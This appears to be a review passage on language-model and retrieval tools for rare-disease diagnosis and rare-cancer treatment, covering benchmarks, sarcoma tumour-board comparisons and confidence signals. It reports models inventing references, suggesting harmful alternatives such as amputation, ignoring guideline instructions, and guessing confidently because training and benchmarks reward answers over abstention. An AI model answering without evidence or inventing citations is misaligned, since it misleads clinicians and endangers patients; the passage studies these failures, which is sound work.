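This is only an estimate. The same calculation gives an *m* of 52% and 61% for two other search methods, and at 61% searching would help at any level of index coverage. Some of the "wrong" reports may also have described similar patients and supported the same answer, which would be less likely if the index contained no closely related diseases. Builders can measure *m* directly by deleting the source reports and rerunning the questions.

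### Combining a model with a ranker

Jiang, Peng and colleagues built a system that separately runs a language model and Phenomizer, an older phenotype ranker, and merges their lists. It takes the first 100 diseases from Phenomizer and up to ten from the language model. A disease scores 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. A small neural network sets the weight of each list for each patient, based on signs such as whether the lists agree and how well the leading diseases fit the patient's features. If Phenomizer's list gets a weight of 0.4 and the language model's gets 0.6, a disease that is second on Phenomizer's list and first on the language model's scores 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

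When the researchers applied the mild correction for leakage, which deletes features supported only by the test patient's own paper, Phenomizer's Recall@1 fell from 44.8% to 12.2%. They also checked whether shorter profiles alone could explain the drop. For 597 patients, deleting features that came only from the patient's paper lowered the score by 23 percentage points, while deleting the same number of similar features from other papers made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the ranker had been matching patients with their own case reports.

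| System, after the correction | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| Phenomizer alone | 12.2% |
| Eight open models (mostly 2024–2025) alone, average | 10.7% |
| The same models combined with Phenomizer, average | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) alone | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash combined with Phenomizer | 21.8% |

Combining the lists helped every model, but the right disease was on at least one of them only 55.1% of the time, which limits what any merging method could achieve. Results were worst for the 510 of 2,227 test patients whose disease lost its entire profile in the correction, which left the ranker with no way to identify it. Judging from the published averages, adding a language model did not make up for the missing profiles, since the combined system ranked almost none of these diseases first. The open models probably could not name them, though a problem in matching disease names to catalogue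 numbers could have had the same effect.

For 90.8% of the correct answers, the disease was in Phenomizer's top 100, so a doctor could see which of the patient's features matched the disease's profile. The combined system was right 52.7% of the time when it moved up a disease that Phenomizer had ranked second to tenth, but only 10.3% of the time when its first choice came from outside the top 100. A tool could use this difference to warn doctors about answers with no support from the profiles.

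### Searching twice with DeepRare

DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, checks its candidate diagnoses by searching again for each one. This second search can find papers the first one missed, because a disease's name is often easier to search for than a list of symptoms.

The second search is less useful for a disease with few published cases. If the only report is about two brothers, the search will return the same report that suggested the disease. DeepRare could then cite that report as confirmation without having found any independent evidence. With 50 published patients, the second search has a much better chance of finding something that rules the disease out.

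DeepRare's Recall@1 ranges from 29% to 73% across its test sets, and differences between the sets could account for much of that range. Without search, the eight open models in the fusion study averaged 10.7% on the Phenopacket Store and 25.7% on RAMEDIS, a set of 624 patients with 74 inherited metabolic diseases. Test sets also differ in how fully they describe each patient. A system with live search may also find a test patient's own published case report, which it cannot do for unpublished hospital patients. The most relevant result for a hospital considering DeepRare is therefore the one from the test set that best resembles its own records.

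A more elaborate search can do worse than a simple one. On OGCaReBench, a version of o4-mini designed to carry out its own research scored 53.5% with access to the web and the same collection of reports. The ordinary o4-mini scored 77.2% when given the five reports that BGE-large ranked highest.

### Eighteen diagnoses from 376 unsolved cases

A case can become solvable because the literature has grown since doctors last looked. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI had o3 Deep Research, a 2025 model that searches the web, review 376 cases that specialists had not solved. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in *NEJM AI* that June. The model received each patient's HPO terms and a filtered table of genetic variants, then proposed possible causes with supporting evidence.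 Experts reviewed its proposals, and a certified laboratory had to confirm any diagnosis. Doctors reached a diagnosis in 18 cases (4.8%).

Many of these diagnoses seem to have rested on evidence that was already well established by the time of the review. Seven of the 18 were rediscoveries, diagnoses that someone outside the research team had already made but that were missing from the team's records. Without them, the yield is 11 cases, or 2.9%. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful or probably harmful. In another, the model suggested DiGeorge syndrome, a well-documented disorder caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22, based on a run of poor-quality readings in the patient's data. The geneticist Catherine Brownstein says in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that some answers were obvious once the model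 pointed them out, because other researchers had linked the gene to the patient's features after her team first examined the case.

OpenAI does not say how many papers or patients supported each diagnosis, so the study cannot show how well the model does when a disease has only one or two published patients. The study also had no comparison group, and reanalysis can produce similar gains without a language model. *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes* reports 33 new diagnoses among 553 patients, or about 6%. Eight came from new OMIM entries, and the other 25 were harmful variants that the earlier analysis had missed. Even in reanalysis, then, new literature may explain only a minority of the successes.

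Checking the suggestions also takes work. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's rare-disease research centre, says the model usually proposed two to about six possible causes for each case. Across 376 cases, that would be roughly 750 to 2,250 suggestions for 18 diagnoses. The researchers did not measure how much time experts spent on the wrong ones.

The model's most striking use of sparse literature came in a case outside the 18 diagnoses. It suggested the gene *S1PR1* for a patient with vitiligo, a heart defect and high blood pressure in the lungs, partly because a paper from about 2000 had proposed a link between the gene and vitiligo. Brownstein says people tend to stop around the fourth page of PubMed results, while the model's search went on to about page 30. Her team is investigating the link, which still needs laboratory evidence.

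## Rare cancers and tumour subtypes

Retrieval helped every model on OGCaReBench, but this result provides little evidence about tumours because Lee and colleagues classed only 12 of the test's 639 questions, and 1,078 of the 53,617 reports in its index, as oncology. Rare cancers also pose a particular problem for retrieval because a rare tumour usually belongs to a more common group with a large literature, and a search can easily return papers on the group when nobody has studied the tumour itself.

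### From a common tumour to a rare subtype

Pathologists divide cancers by tissue type, site and, increasingly, mutation, and each division leaves fewer published patients per group. Suppose papers describe 10,000 patients with a common cancer. If 2% have an unusual tissue type, 10% of those have it at an unusual site, and 5% of those carry a particular mutation, only one patient has all three features. A literature audit would put the common cancer in the highest tier, but this subtype belongs in the 1–4 tier.

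Sarcomas, which are cancers of connective tissue, include many very rare types. In *Ultra-Rare Sarcomas*, Stacchiotti, Frezza and colleagues describe how experts from 30 reference centres agreed to define a sarcoma as ultra-rare if doctors diagnose about one new case per million people per year, or fewer. This definition uses incidence (new cases) instead of prevalence. The experts chose the cut-off because large trials become very hard to run below it. They listed 56 ultra-rare types in soft tissue and 21 in bone, which together make up about 20% of all sarcomas.

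The most detailed incidence figures come from France, where specialist pathologists review every suspected sarcoma. De Pinieux, Karanian and colleagues counted 25,172 patients between 2013 and 2016 in *Nationwide incidence of sarcomas and connective tissue tumors of intermediate malignancy* (2021).

| Tumour | New patients in four years | Per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal stromal tumour | 3,272 | 12.4 |
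| Ewing sarcoma | 614 | 2.3 |
| Epithelioid sarcoma | 120 | 0.46 |
| Alveolar soft part sarcoma | 31 | 0.12 |
| *CIC*-rearranged sarcoma | 11 | 0.04 |
| *BCOR*-rearranged sarcoma | 7 | 0.03 |
| Malignant tenosynovial giant cell tumour | 2 | 0.008 |

A PubMed search found dedicated phase III trials for 14 of the 35 tumour types and groups with an incidence above one per million, but for only 6 of the 130 with a lower incidence.

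Even the list of ultra-rare types understates the problem, because the experts did not subdivide types by mutation, site or age. Site alone can make a big difference. In the retroperitoneum, the space at the back of the abdomen, five types account for about 93% of sarcomas, and most of the roughly 70 subtypes share the rest, according to *Practical Management of Adult Ultra-Rare Primary Retroperitoneal Soft Tissue Sarcoma*. *Sinonasal Sarcomas Management*, a consensus statement on sarcomas of the nose and sinuses, relies on very limited literature, much of it about the head and neck as a whole.

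### How treatment carries over from the parent tumour

Malignant tenosynovial giant cell tumour, listed in the last row of the table, has a much more common non-malignant relative that grows in and around joints. Researchers were able to run a randomised trial of pexidartinib in the non-malignant tumour, and US regulators approved the drug in 2019. Stacchiotti and colleagues say that such a trial is not feasible for the malignant form.

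Suppose a doctor asks a retrieval tool how to treat malignant tenosynovial giant cell tumour. Papers on the non-malignant tumour contain almost every word of that name, so if the tool keeps five passages, all five may come from those papers. The language model then recommends pexidartinib because the passages report that it shrinks tenosynovial giant cell tumours. As in the earlier example of the seizure drug, the citation is genuine but the evidence comes from another disease. The only clue to the mismatch was the word "malignant", which is missing from the answer.

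Some tools search for the broader cancer type instead of the patient's subtype. In *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues (2025) tested a PubMed-based tool on patients whose cases had gone to a molecular tumour board, a panel that chooses treatments using a tumour's mutations. Long search queries returned too many irrelevant papers, so the researchers searched only for the broader cancer type and the mutated gene. They then gave the model the full diagnosis and asked for the best treatment, so it had to answer a question about the subtype using papers retrieved for the broader type.

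In a test of Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, 82.5% of the 40 answers cited at least one article on the cancer type, but only 50% cited one that mentioned the mutation. About 17% of all references did not exist. Board members found that 32% of the answers matched the board's own treatment and another 16% were plausible alternatives. When a clinician wrote the search queries, 25% matched and 37.5% were plausible alternatives. These scores are a poor guide to current tools because the model was small and dated, and the test was not limited to rare tumours. A stronger model would probably invent fewer references, but the same search would still return papers about the parent cancer type.

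### When borrowing is sound

Stacchiotti and colleagues note that American, European and Japanese guidelines often suggest treating ultra-rare sarcomas with drugs approved only for other uses, sometimes as the first treatment. In 2021, only one of the 56 ultra-rare soft-tissue sarcomas had a drug approved specifically for it, so without off-label use most of these patients would have no drug to try.

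Borrowing evidence from one tumour type for another is safest when the two share a drug target and trials have shown that the drug works across many tumour types. For example, larotrectinib blocks the proteins made by fused *NTRK* genes. Drilon and colleagues (2018) gave it to 55 patients who had these fusions and 17 types of cancer between them, and tumours shrank substantially in 75% of the patients. This is reasonable evidence that the drug could help a patient who has the same fusion in a cancer type the trial didn't include.

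A drug that works against a mutation in one cancer may not work against the same mutation in another. Hyman and colleagues (2015) gave vemurafenib, a melanoma drug, to patients with other cancers that carried the same type of *BRAF* mutation. It shrank tumours in 8 of 19 patients with lung cancer but in none of the 10 with colorectal cancer who took it alone. Colorectal cancer cells can resist the drug by activating another growth signal, EGFR. A tool that matched drugs to mutations without considering the type of cancer would have recommended vemurafenib for both cancers.

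The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) has proposed a minimum standard for drugs that might work regardless of tumour type. *Large language models-enabled digital twins for precision medicine in rare gynecological tumors* (Lammert, Pfarr and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard as requiring at least one in five patients to respond in each of at least four tumour types, with at least five patients per type. Requiring several types makes a lucky result much less likely. If a drug helped only 5% of patients, the chance of at least one response among five patients would be 23% in a single type, but only about 0.3% in all four. A drug that meets the standard could still work poorly in a fifth type, just as vemurafenib worked poorly in colorectal cancer.

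Three evidence scales can help a tool to show when it is borrowing:

- OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations, has separate levels for evidence in the patient's tumour type and in others. Level 2 means that expert guidelines recommend using the mutation to choose an approved drug "in this indication". Level 3B means that the evidence comes from "another indication".
- ESCAT, ESMO's scale, puts targets that are ready for routine use in tier I and those with promising but incomplete evidence in tier II. Evidence from a different tumour type belongs in tier III.
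- CIViC, an open database, grades the kind of study, from A for established associations through C for case studies to E for indirect inference. CIViC's *Evidence Level* defines E as at least one step removed from a direct link between a mutation and its clinical relevance.

CIViC records the tumour type in a separate field, so a tool that displays only the evidence-level letter could present strong evidence from melanoma as strong evidence for a sarcoma. The same error can occur with OncoKB unless the tool looks up the level for the patient's tumour. In OncoKB's *Data Release v4.18* (2024), the *KRAS* G12C mutation moved to level 1 in colorectal cancer after US regulators approved a *KRAS* inhibitor combined with an antibody against EGFR. The same mutation was at level 2 in biliary tract cancer.

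There is less evidence on how well the scales predict a patient's response. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Data show how ESMO's scales and recommendations can guide the optimisation* describes 111 patients who received matched drugs in early trials at one Barcelona hospital. Tumours responded in 41% of patients with tier I targets and 32.3% of those with tier II targets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study did not include tier III, which would cover most cases where evidence from a parent tumour type is applied to a subtype.

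### Older papers under newer classifications

The World Health Organization (WHO) periodically revises its classification of tumours, but older papers keep the names that were current when they were written. The French data show how quickly patients can move between categories. In 2014, WHO brought back high-grade endometrial stromal sarcoma, a cancer of the womb, as a separate diagnosis. Many of these tumours would previously have been classified as undifferentiated uterine sarcoma.

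| New patients in France | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade endometrial stromal sarcoma | 1 | 5 | 13 | 22 |
| Undifferentiated uterine sarcoma | 37 | 49 | 38 | 17 |
| Both together | 38 | 54 | 51 | 39 |

The total was almost the same in 2016 as in 2013, which suggests that pathologists were relabelling tumours and that the disease was not becoming more common, although de Pinieux and colleagues say only that the meaning of such changes is unclear. A search for the newer name will miss most of the older patients, and a search for "undifferentiated uterine sarcoma" will return a mixture of the two diseases.

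Reclassification does more harm to the literature on the rarer disease. The WHO gave *CIC*- and *BCOR*-rearranged sarcomas their own entries in its tumour classification in 2020, and before that many doctors treated them as forms of Ewing sarcoma. If older studies mixed the three in the proportions seen in France, about 3% of their "Ewing" patients had one of the two rarer tumours. That would barely change the findings on Ewing sarcoma, but much of the early evidence on the rarer tumours would be labelled as Ewing sarcoma.

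Some older reports also have the wrong diagnosis. Doctors outside reference centres misclassify about 20% of sarcomas, according to Stacchiotti and colleagues. *A European project on incidence, treatment, and outcome of sarcoma* reports that the International Classification of Diseases codes sarcomas of internal organs under the organ. A developer who selects sarcoma patients by hospital code will therefore miss these tumours.

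Builders can reduce these errors by recording which edition of the WHO classification each paper used. They can then count older papers without genetic results only toward the broader group, as the literature audit does with papers on renamed syndromes.

### Four language models and 21 sarcoma boards

*The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with specialist tumour boards at 20 German centres and one Austrian centre. The boards had already given recommendations for five difficult cases of localised sarcoma. On 14 February 2025, the researchers gave the same cases to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2-vision 90B, with instructions to act as a panel of sarcoma experts in Germany. They asked each model about each case 21 times, in a new conversation each time. They did not give the models a search tool.

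| Case | Boards' most common plan | Boards choosing it | Models with the same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedifferentiated liposarcoma, groin | Chemotherapy with heat treatment, surgery, radiotherapy | 3 of 21 | None |
| Myxoid liposarcoma, shoulder blade | Radiotherapy, then surgery | 13 of 21 | Claude |
| Recurrent dedifferentiated liposarcoma, retroperitoneum | Radiotherapy, then surgery | 7 of 21 | Claude, o1 |
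| Well-differentiated liposarcoma, retroperitoneum | Surgery alone | 11 of 21 | All four |
| Pleomorphic rhabdomyosarcoma, back of the knee | Three plans tied | 2 of 21 each | None |

Claude therefore agreed with the most common plan in 60% of cases, o1 in 40%, and the other two in 20% each. The boards often disagreed with one another, and a board picked at random would have agreed with the most common plan in only 34–38% of cases, depending on how one counts the tie. By this measure, Claude did better than a typical board, although five cases are far too few to rank them.

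More worryingly, some models recommended plans that no board had chosen. In 6 of the 20 combinations of model and case, all in the first two cases, the model's most frequent answer was such a plan. In another seven, only one board had chosen the model's most frequent answer.

Claude also seems to have applied one general plan to different subtypes. It recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery for each of the first three cases. None of the boards chose that plan for the first case, 13 chose it for the second and seven for the third. Llama recommended the same sequence of chemotherapy, surgery and radiotherapy for three of the five cases. The models may have been applying what they had learned about sarcomas in general, but this is only one possible explanation, and Li and colleagues did not test it. Claude gave the same answer all 21 times in every case, including the two in which it disagreed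 with the boards, so its consistency did not show that its answers were correct.

The researchers also asked for the best alternative treatment, and some of the answers could have harmed patients. The patient with well-differentiated liposarcoma had worsening digestive problems and a stomach that was not emptying properly, but Claude, o1 and DeepSeek still suggested monitoring the tumour without treatment in at least 19 of 21 runs each. For the tumour behind the knee, DeepSeek suggested amputation in 18 of 21 runs, although under the German guideline, doctors should first explore every way of saving the limb.

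The models often did not follow the instruction to act as German experts. The share of answers that cited the German guideline ranged from 24.8% for o1 to 55.2% for Llama. DeepSeek relied on guidelines from elsewhere in 39.0% of its answers, and o1 gave no source in 62.9%. Guidelines mostly agree, but some differences affect treatment. For example, European doctors often use the drug TNF-α when they perfuse a limb with chemotherapy, but US regulators have not approved it. Li and colleagues suggest retrieval from the German guideline as a remedy. That should help with national differences, but it cannot settle questions on which 21 boards using similar guidelines disagreed.

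A larger study had more encouraging results. In *When AI joins the table*, Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the referral letters of 138 sarcoma patients at one German hospital and told it to follow the German guideline, again without a search tool. Two experts scored how well its advice matched the board's, with a median of 0.857 out of 1. A high score was probably easier to achieve than in the 21-centre study because most patients had more common sarcomas, the experts gave partial credit, and there was only one board to match. GPT-4o still got the order of treatments wrong for 23.2% of patients, and the chemotherapy wrong for 18 of the 64 who needed it.

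Dehdab and colleagues found no significant difference between sarcoma subtypes, but their study had too few patients with the rarest subtypes to detect one. It included three patients with desmoplastic small round cell tumour, two with rhabdomyosarcoma and one with alveolar soft part sarcoma.

### Counting the evidence for uterine carcinosarcoma

Lammert and colleagues built a tool to find treatments for a 77-year-old woman whose uterine carcinosarcoma, an aggressive cancer of the womb, had spread. Her tumour had high levels of PD-L1, a protein that can shield cancer cells from the immune system. Checkpoint inhibitors such as pembrolizumab block this shielding, so the doctors wanted to know whether her PD-L1 result made these drugs a good choice.

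The tool's search returned 663 papers, and a language model extracted data from them. The amount of evidence falls quickly as the question becomes more specific.

| Level | Published evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Uterine carcinosarcoma, any topic | 663 papers, some on other uterine and ovarian cancers | A general description and the usual chemotherapy |
| Treated with checkpoint inhibitors | 215 patients in 15 studies | Few unselected patients respond (0–10% in phase II trials) |
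| Individual outcomes reported | 14 patients in 8 studies | Some patients respond, a few for more than a year |
| PD-L1 status known | 10 patients, 3 of them positive | No reliable comparison by PD-L1 status |
| PD-L1-positive, with no other known reason to respond | 0 patients | Nothing |

The last row is empty because two of the three PD-L1-positive patients had a DNA repair defect and the third had a very large number of mutations. Both traits affect how well checkpoint inhibitors work, and the woman had neither. A tool could cite dozens of real papers on her cancer without finding a patient who matched her in PD-L1 status and both traits.

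Lammert and colleagues then looked for patients with similar markers in their own hospital's records. Besides the woman, they found six who had taken checkpoint inhibitors: four with cervical cancer, one with another type of uterine cancer and one with pancreatic cancer. Four of the six responded (95% confidence interval about 22–96%). That is a reason to study PD-L1 further, but no tumour type had the five patients that ESMO's standard requires. The woman had a partial response to pembrolizumab that had lasted more than 30 months, but she also had radiotherapy, so it is unclear how much the drug contributed.

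The tool also used a database of 404,265 cases extracted from 655 papers to plan her next treatment. That averages more than 600 cases per paper, so many of the patients must have had other cancers. The researchers had searched only for uterine and endometrial carcinosarcoma, but trials often include these patients alongside those with more common gynaecological cancers. In one trial that the tool cited, the drug sacituzumab govitecan shrank tumours in 35% of 20 patients with endometrial cancer, but only three of the 22 patients enrolled had carcinosarcoma. The trial supports testing the drug in carcinosarcoma, but the 35% figure does not estimate how often the drug would work in that cancer.

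The study gives no overall score for the tool's treatment suggestions. The model extracted data much more reliably from papers than from hospital records. It was right about 97% of the items checked from papers, but from the hospital's clinical reports it correctly extracted the time until the cancer progressed for only one of seven patients.

The evidence was much better for HER2, another marker in the same cancer. HER2 is a protein on the surface of some tumour cells, and trastuzumab deruxtecan is a drug that targets it. In a phase II trial of the drug in 32 patients with recurrent uterine carcinosarcoma, tumours responded in 54.5% of the 22 patients with high HER2 levels and 70% of the 10 with low levels. The groups are too small to show which patients benefit more, but a tool could cite this trial without relying on evidence from another cancer. An earlier test had found HER2 in some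 of the woman's tumour cells, and the tool suggested a new biopsy to confirm the result because a tumour's HER2 status can change over time.

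## Why systems answer questions they have no evidence for

A tool can recommend a drug that has never been tested on the tumour in question even when every part of the software is working as designed. The search returns the passages closest to the query, and the language model writes a plausible answer from them, but neither step checks whether the passages are about the right disease. Developers could add such a check, but the obvious signals to base it on, the search score and any uncertainty expressed in the model's answer, are less reliable than they seem.

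### Scores that change meaning between patients

A nearest-neighbour search always returns something unless it has a minimum score, and that minimum is hard to choose because the same score can be excellent for one query and poor for another. BM25 adds up the weights of matching words, so a long query can reach a high score from many weak matches. A phenotype ranker that adds up matching features has the same problem when a patient has a long feature list.

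Jiang and colleagues measured this effect in two text-search models. In the one they built, the top score had a correlation of 0.97 with query length. They found no such relation in the released version of ColBERTv2, which pads every query to the same length.

LIRICAL gives each disease a likelihood ratio and a probability, and both rank the diseases in the same order. The likelihood ratios can exceed 10²⁹, so the leading disease's probability is at the top of its range for 79.8% of patients. A reported probability near 100% is therefore very little help in telling which of those patients have the right diagnosis.

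### What the gap between two scores removes

Jiang and colleagues write the score of candidate disease *d* for patient *x* as a sum of two parts:

*s*(*d*|*x*) = *b*(*x*) + *r*(*d*|*x*)

The first part of the score, *b*(*x*), is the same for every candidate. It includes irrelevant influences, such as the number of recorded features, but also useful evidence of how well the index fits this patient. The second part, *r*(*d*|*x*), is specific to the candidate. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest cancels *b*(*x*) and leaves *r*₁ − *r*₂.

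An invented example with four candidate diseases shows what this does.

| Patient | *b*(*x*) | Four scores | Top score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long feature list, two diseases fit about equally well | 10 | 11.5, 11, 9, 8.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| B: short list, one disease clearly fits best | 6 | 9, 5, 5, 5 | 9 | 4 |
| C: short list, right disease missing from the index | 2 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 4 |
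| D: long list, right disease missing from the index | 7 | 10, 6, 6, 6 | 10 | 4 |

The top score gives patient A the most confident diagnosis, even though A's two leading diseases are nearly tied. The gap between the two highest scores correctly rates B's diagnosis as more certain than A's. But the gap cannot distinguish B from C, whose disease is not in the index. C's scores are all low, but that difference is contained in *b*(*x*), which the gap cancels out. Although the top score does separate B from C, it fails on D, whose long feature list raised every score by five points.

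Comparing the leader with the average of the other three does not help, because it also gives 4 for B, C and D. Any comparison among one patient's candidates cancels *b*(*x*) if its weights sum to zero. A builder needs information from outside the list of candidates to recover the lost evidence, such as how much of the score comes from the length of the query.

A signal that is good for judging whether the leading candidate is right may therefore be bad for judging whether any right candidate is on the list. For the first task, the gap can be much better than the top score. Exomiser, using features only, ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of ultra-rare patients. This rose to 29.0% among the 10% of patients with the largest gaps, but was at most 4.3% when the 10% were chosen by top score, because so many patients were tied near the maximum.

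A builder needs cases with known diagnoses to find out whether the top score or the gap between the top two scores is the better signal of a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues prove that past scores alone are not enough, using two imaginary systems that produce identical scores and are each right half the time. The first system's top answer is right whenever the gap is above its median, and the second's is right whenever the top score is above its median. Answering only the half of cases with the largest gaps gives 100% accuracy in the first system and 50% in the second.

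### Hiding the right documents

Jiang and colleagues tested for the presence of relevant evidence using SciFact, a set of 300 scientific claims and 5,183 abstracts, with ColBERTv2 as the search model. Hiding a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the abstracts left 26, 71 or 151 claims with no relevant abstract.

The table gives each signal's AUROC. For presence, this is the probability that the signal is higher for a random claim that still has a relevant abstract than for a random claim that has none, so 0.5 is chance level. For correctness, it compares claims whose top result is right with claims whose top result is wrong, using only claims that still have a relevant abstract.

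| Question | Abstracts hidden | Top score | Gap | Top score minus average of next nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 10% | 0.696 | 0.647 | 0.673 |
| Presence | 25% | 0.717 | 0.680 | 0.717 |
| Presence | 50% | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.738 |
| Correctness | 10% | 0.759 | 0.835 | 0.814 |
| Correctness | 25% | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.809 |
| Correctness | 50% | 0.794 | 0.836 | 0.857 |

The gap was the worst of the three for presence every time. For correctness, it was the best at 10% and 25%, but the comparison with the next nine did better at 50%. The test itself may explain some of the gap's weakness on presence, because hiding abstracts at random also removes runners-up, which makes the gap noisier. The 10% result for presence is also based on only 26 unanswerable claims.

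For a tool builder, the more important result is that none of the signals detected presence well. Even the best, which scored 0.738, would rank about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

A second test matched 12,741 disease mentions to a medical vocabulary with some entries hidden. With an embedding search, whose scores have a fixed range, the top score detected missing entries fairly well (0.841 with a quarter of the entries hidden, against 0.787 for the gap). With BM25, the top score reached only 0.657, against 0.721 for the gap. Jiang and colleagues had predicted that the top score would do better here too, but it did worse because it mostly reflected the words in the query. When they subtracted the query's own word weights, the corrected score reached 0.767. So a presence check can work if builders correct for the query, though nobody has shown that these figures carry over to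 patients.

### A better-known sister disease

A search on a rare disease often returns accurate text about its wider disease family, such as the parent cancer of a tumour subtype. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested how language models respond to such text. They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats or should not be used in. Each question offered five diseases, most of them closely related, and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The page supplied with the question named the right disease, named only its family, or named neither.

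The first figure in each cell of this table is the share of questions the model declined to answer, and the second is the share of its answers that were right. All four models date from 2024.

| Model | Disease named | Only family named | Neither named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% / 95% | 55% / 59% | 84% / 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8% / 84% | 18% / 46% | 45% / 56% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 20% / 91% | 43% / 53% | 75% / 60% |
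| Qwen2.5 14B | 29% / 96% | 59% / 58% | 86% / 83% |

When a page named only the disease's family, the models answered far more often than when the page was uninformative, and were wrong about half the time. The three groups of questions were about different diseases, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited 130 pages that named the right disease. The three smaller models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often when the researchers replaced the disease's name with the family's name than when they deleted the sentence naming the disease. This is good evidence that the family name itself causes the guessing. For example, one page said that the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, while the expected answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All the models answered with some kind of bacterial pneumonia.

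The models' probabilities for the six options were little help in identifying wrong guesses. When the four models guessed wrong, they gave their chosen option an average probability of between 0.77 and 0.99.

When a model has to choose a disease within a family, simply picking the most-studied one can be more accurate. Rayeed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on 410 facts for which the text named only the family and listed its members, typically 14. The model picked a correct disease 35.9% of the time. A rule that ignored the drug and picked the disease with the most PubMed abstracts was correct 46.8% of the time. Most errors in this part of the study were either a better-studied disease in the same family, such as ovarian carcinoma instead of a malignant germ cell tumour of the ovary, or a genuine use of the drug that the database had missed.

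Guessing the best-known disease in a group of related diseases is therefore a sensible strategy on average, so it is hard to train a system not to do it. The guess is always wrong for patients who have the least-studied disease in the group.

The models behaved better without a list of options. In a check on 120 questions, no model named the exact disease when given a page that covered only the disease's family, but 17.5–45.0% of the answers named the family. Naming the family is a reasonable fallback when the evidence is limited, but it can't earn credit on a multiple-choice test.

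### Text that makes a model less cautious

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of general-knowledge questions, calls a context sufficient if someone could draw a plausible answer to the question from it, even if that answer is false. The test therefore detects missing evidence but not false evidence, and the bixonimania preprints would count as sufficient context for a question about bixonimania. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples, to sort about 1,450 questions from three collections by whether their context was sufficient.

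Search made the models less likely to decline.

| Model (2024) | Declined without search | Declined with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Much of this drop is desirable, because search had answered some of the questions. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may raise a model's confidence, though they did not measure confidence directly.

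Rayeed and colleagues' results complicate that explanation. In their test, the three smaller models declined to answer 28.5 points more often when given a page that named neither the disease nor its family than when given no page. A page that named only the family raised the rate by 14.7 points. Irrelevant text can therefore make a model decline more often, and the danger comes from text that looks like part of an answer. A search for a disease missing from the index tends to return such text, since the closest matches in the index share some of the patient's features.

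Telling the model that it may decline helps in some settings. *EidosDoc* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about documents, reports that GPT-4o correctly refused in 94% of cases with insufficient evidence when its instructions allowed it to. Rayeed and colleagues had less success with an instruction not to answer from a broad category. It raised refusals by 15.2 points on family-only pages, but also by 14.0 on uninformative pages and 9.1 on pages that named the disease. The models refused more often in general without getting better at recognising the problem. The two results may differ because of the kind of text the models were given. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Setiawan in which such instructions failed when passages were misleading but not when passages were missing.

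### Why a guess pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace unsupported answers to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it has seen them. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of the share missing from it. They show that if 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining.

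The age at which two brothers with an unnamed syndrome fell ill is a similar fact and may appear in only one paper. The comparison is loose, because some features of a disease can be inferred from its gene, and the result applies only to models before further training. Still, the result explains why errors should be most common for diseases with the least published literature.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

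Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. They did not train a model under this rule to see whether it would guess less.

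*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect support. It tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and counted how often each model declined, expressed doubt or asked for missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with patient details missing, the models almost never did any of these three things.

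Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 24% less often on average than the versions without it, even on mathematics and science questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of open models through its training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the models worse at abstaining, as one would expect if rewards for right answers encourage guessing. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but do not indicate this in their answers.

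Rare-disease tests create the same incentive to answer every question. Every case in the Phenopacket Store and OGCaReBench has a known answer, so a tool loses no points on either test for never declining, and its scores don't show developers that it answers even when it has no evidence.

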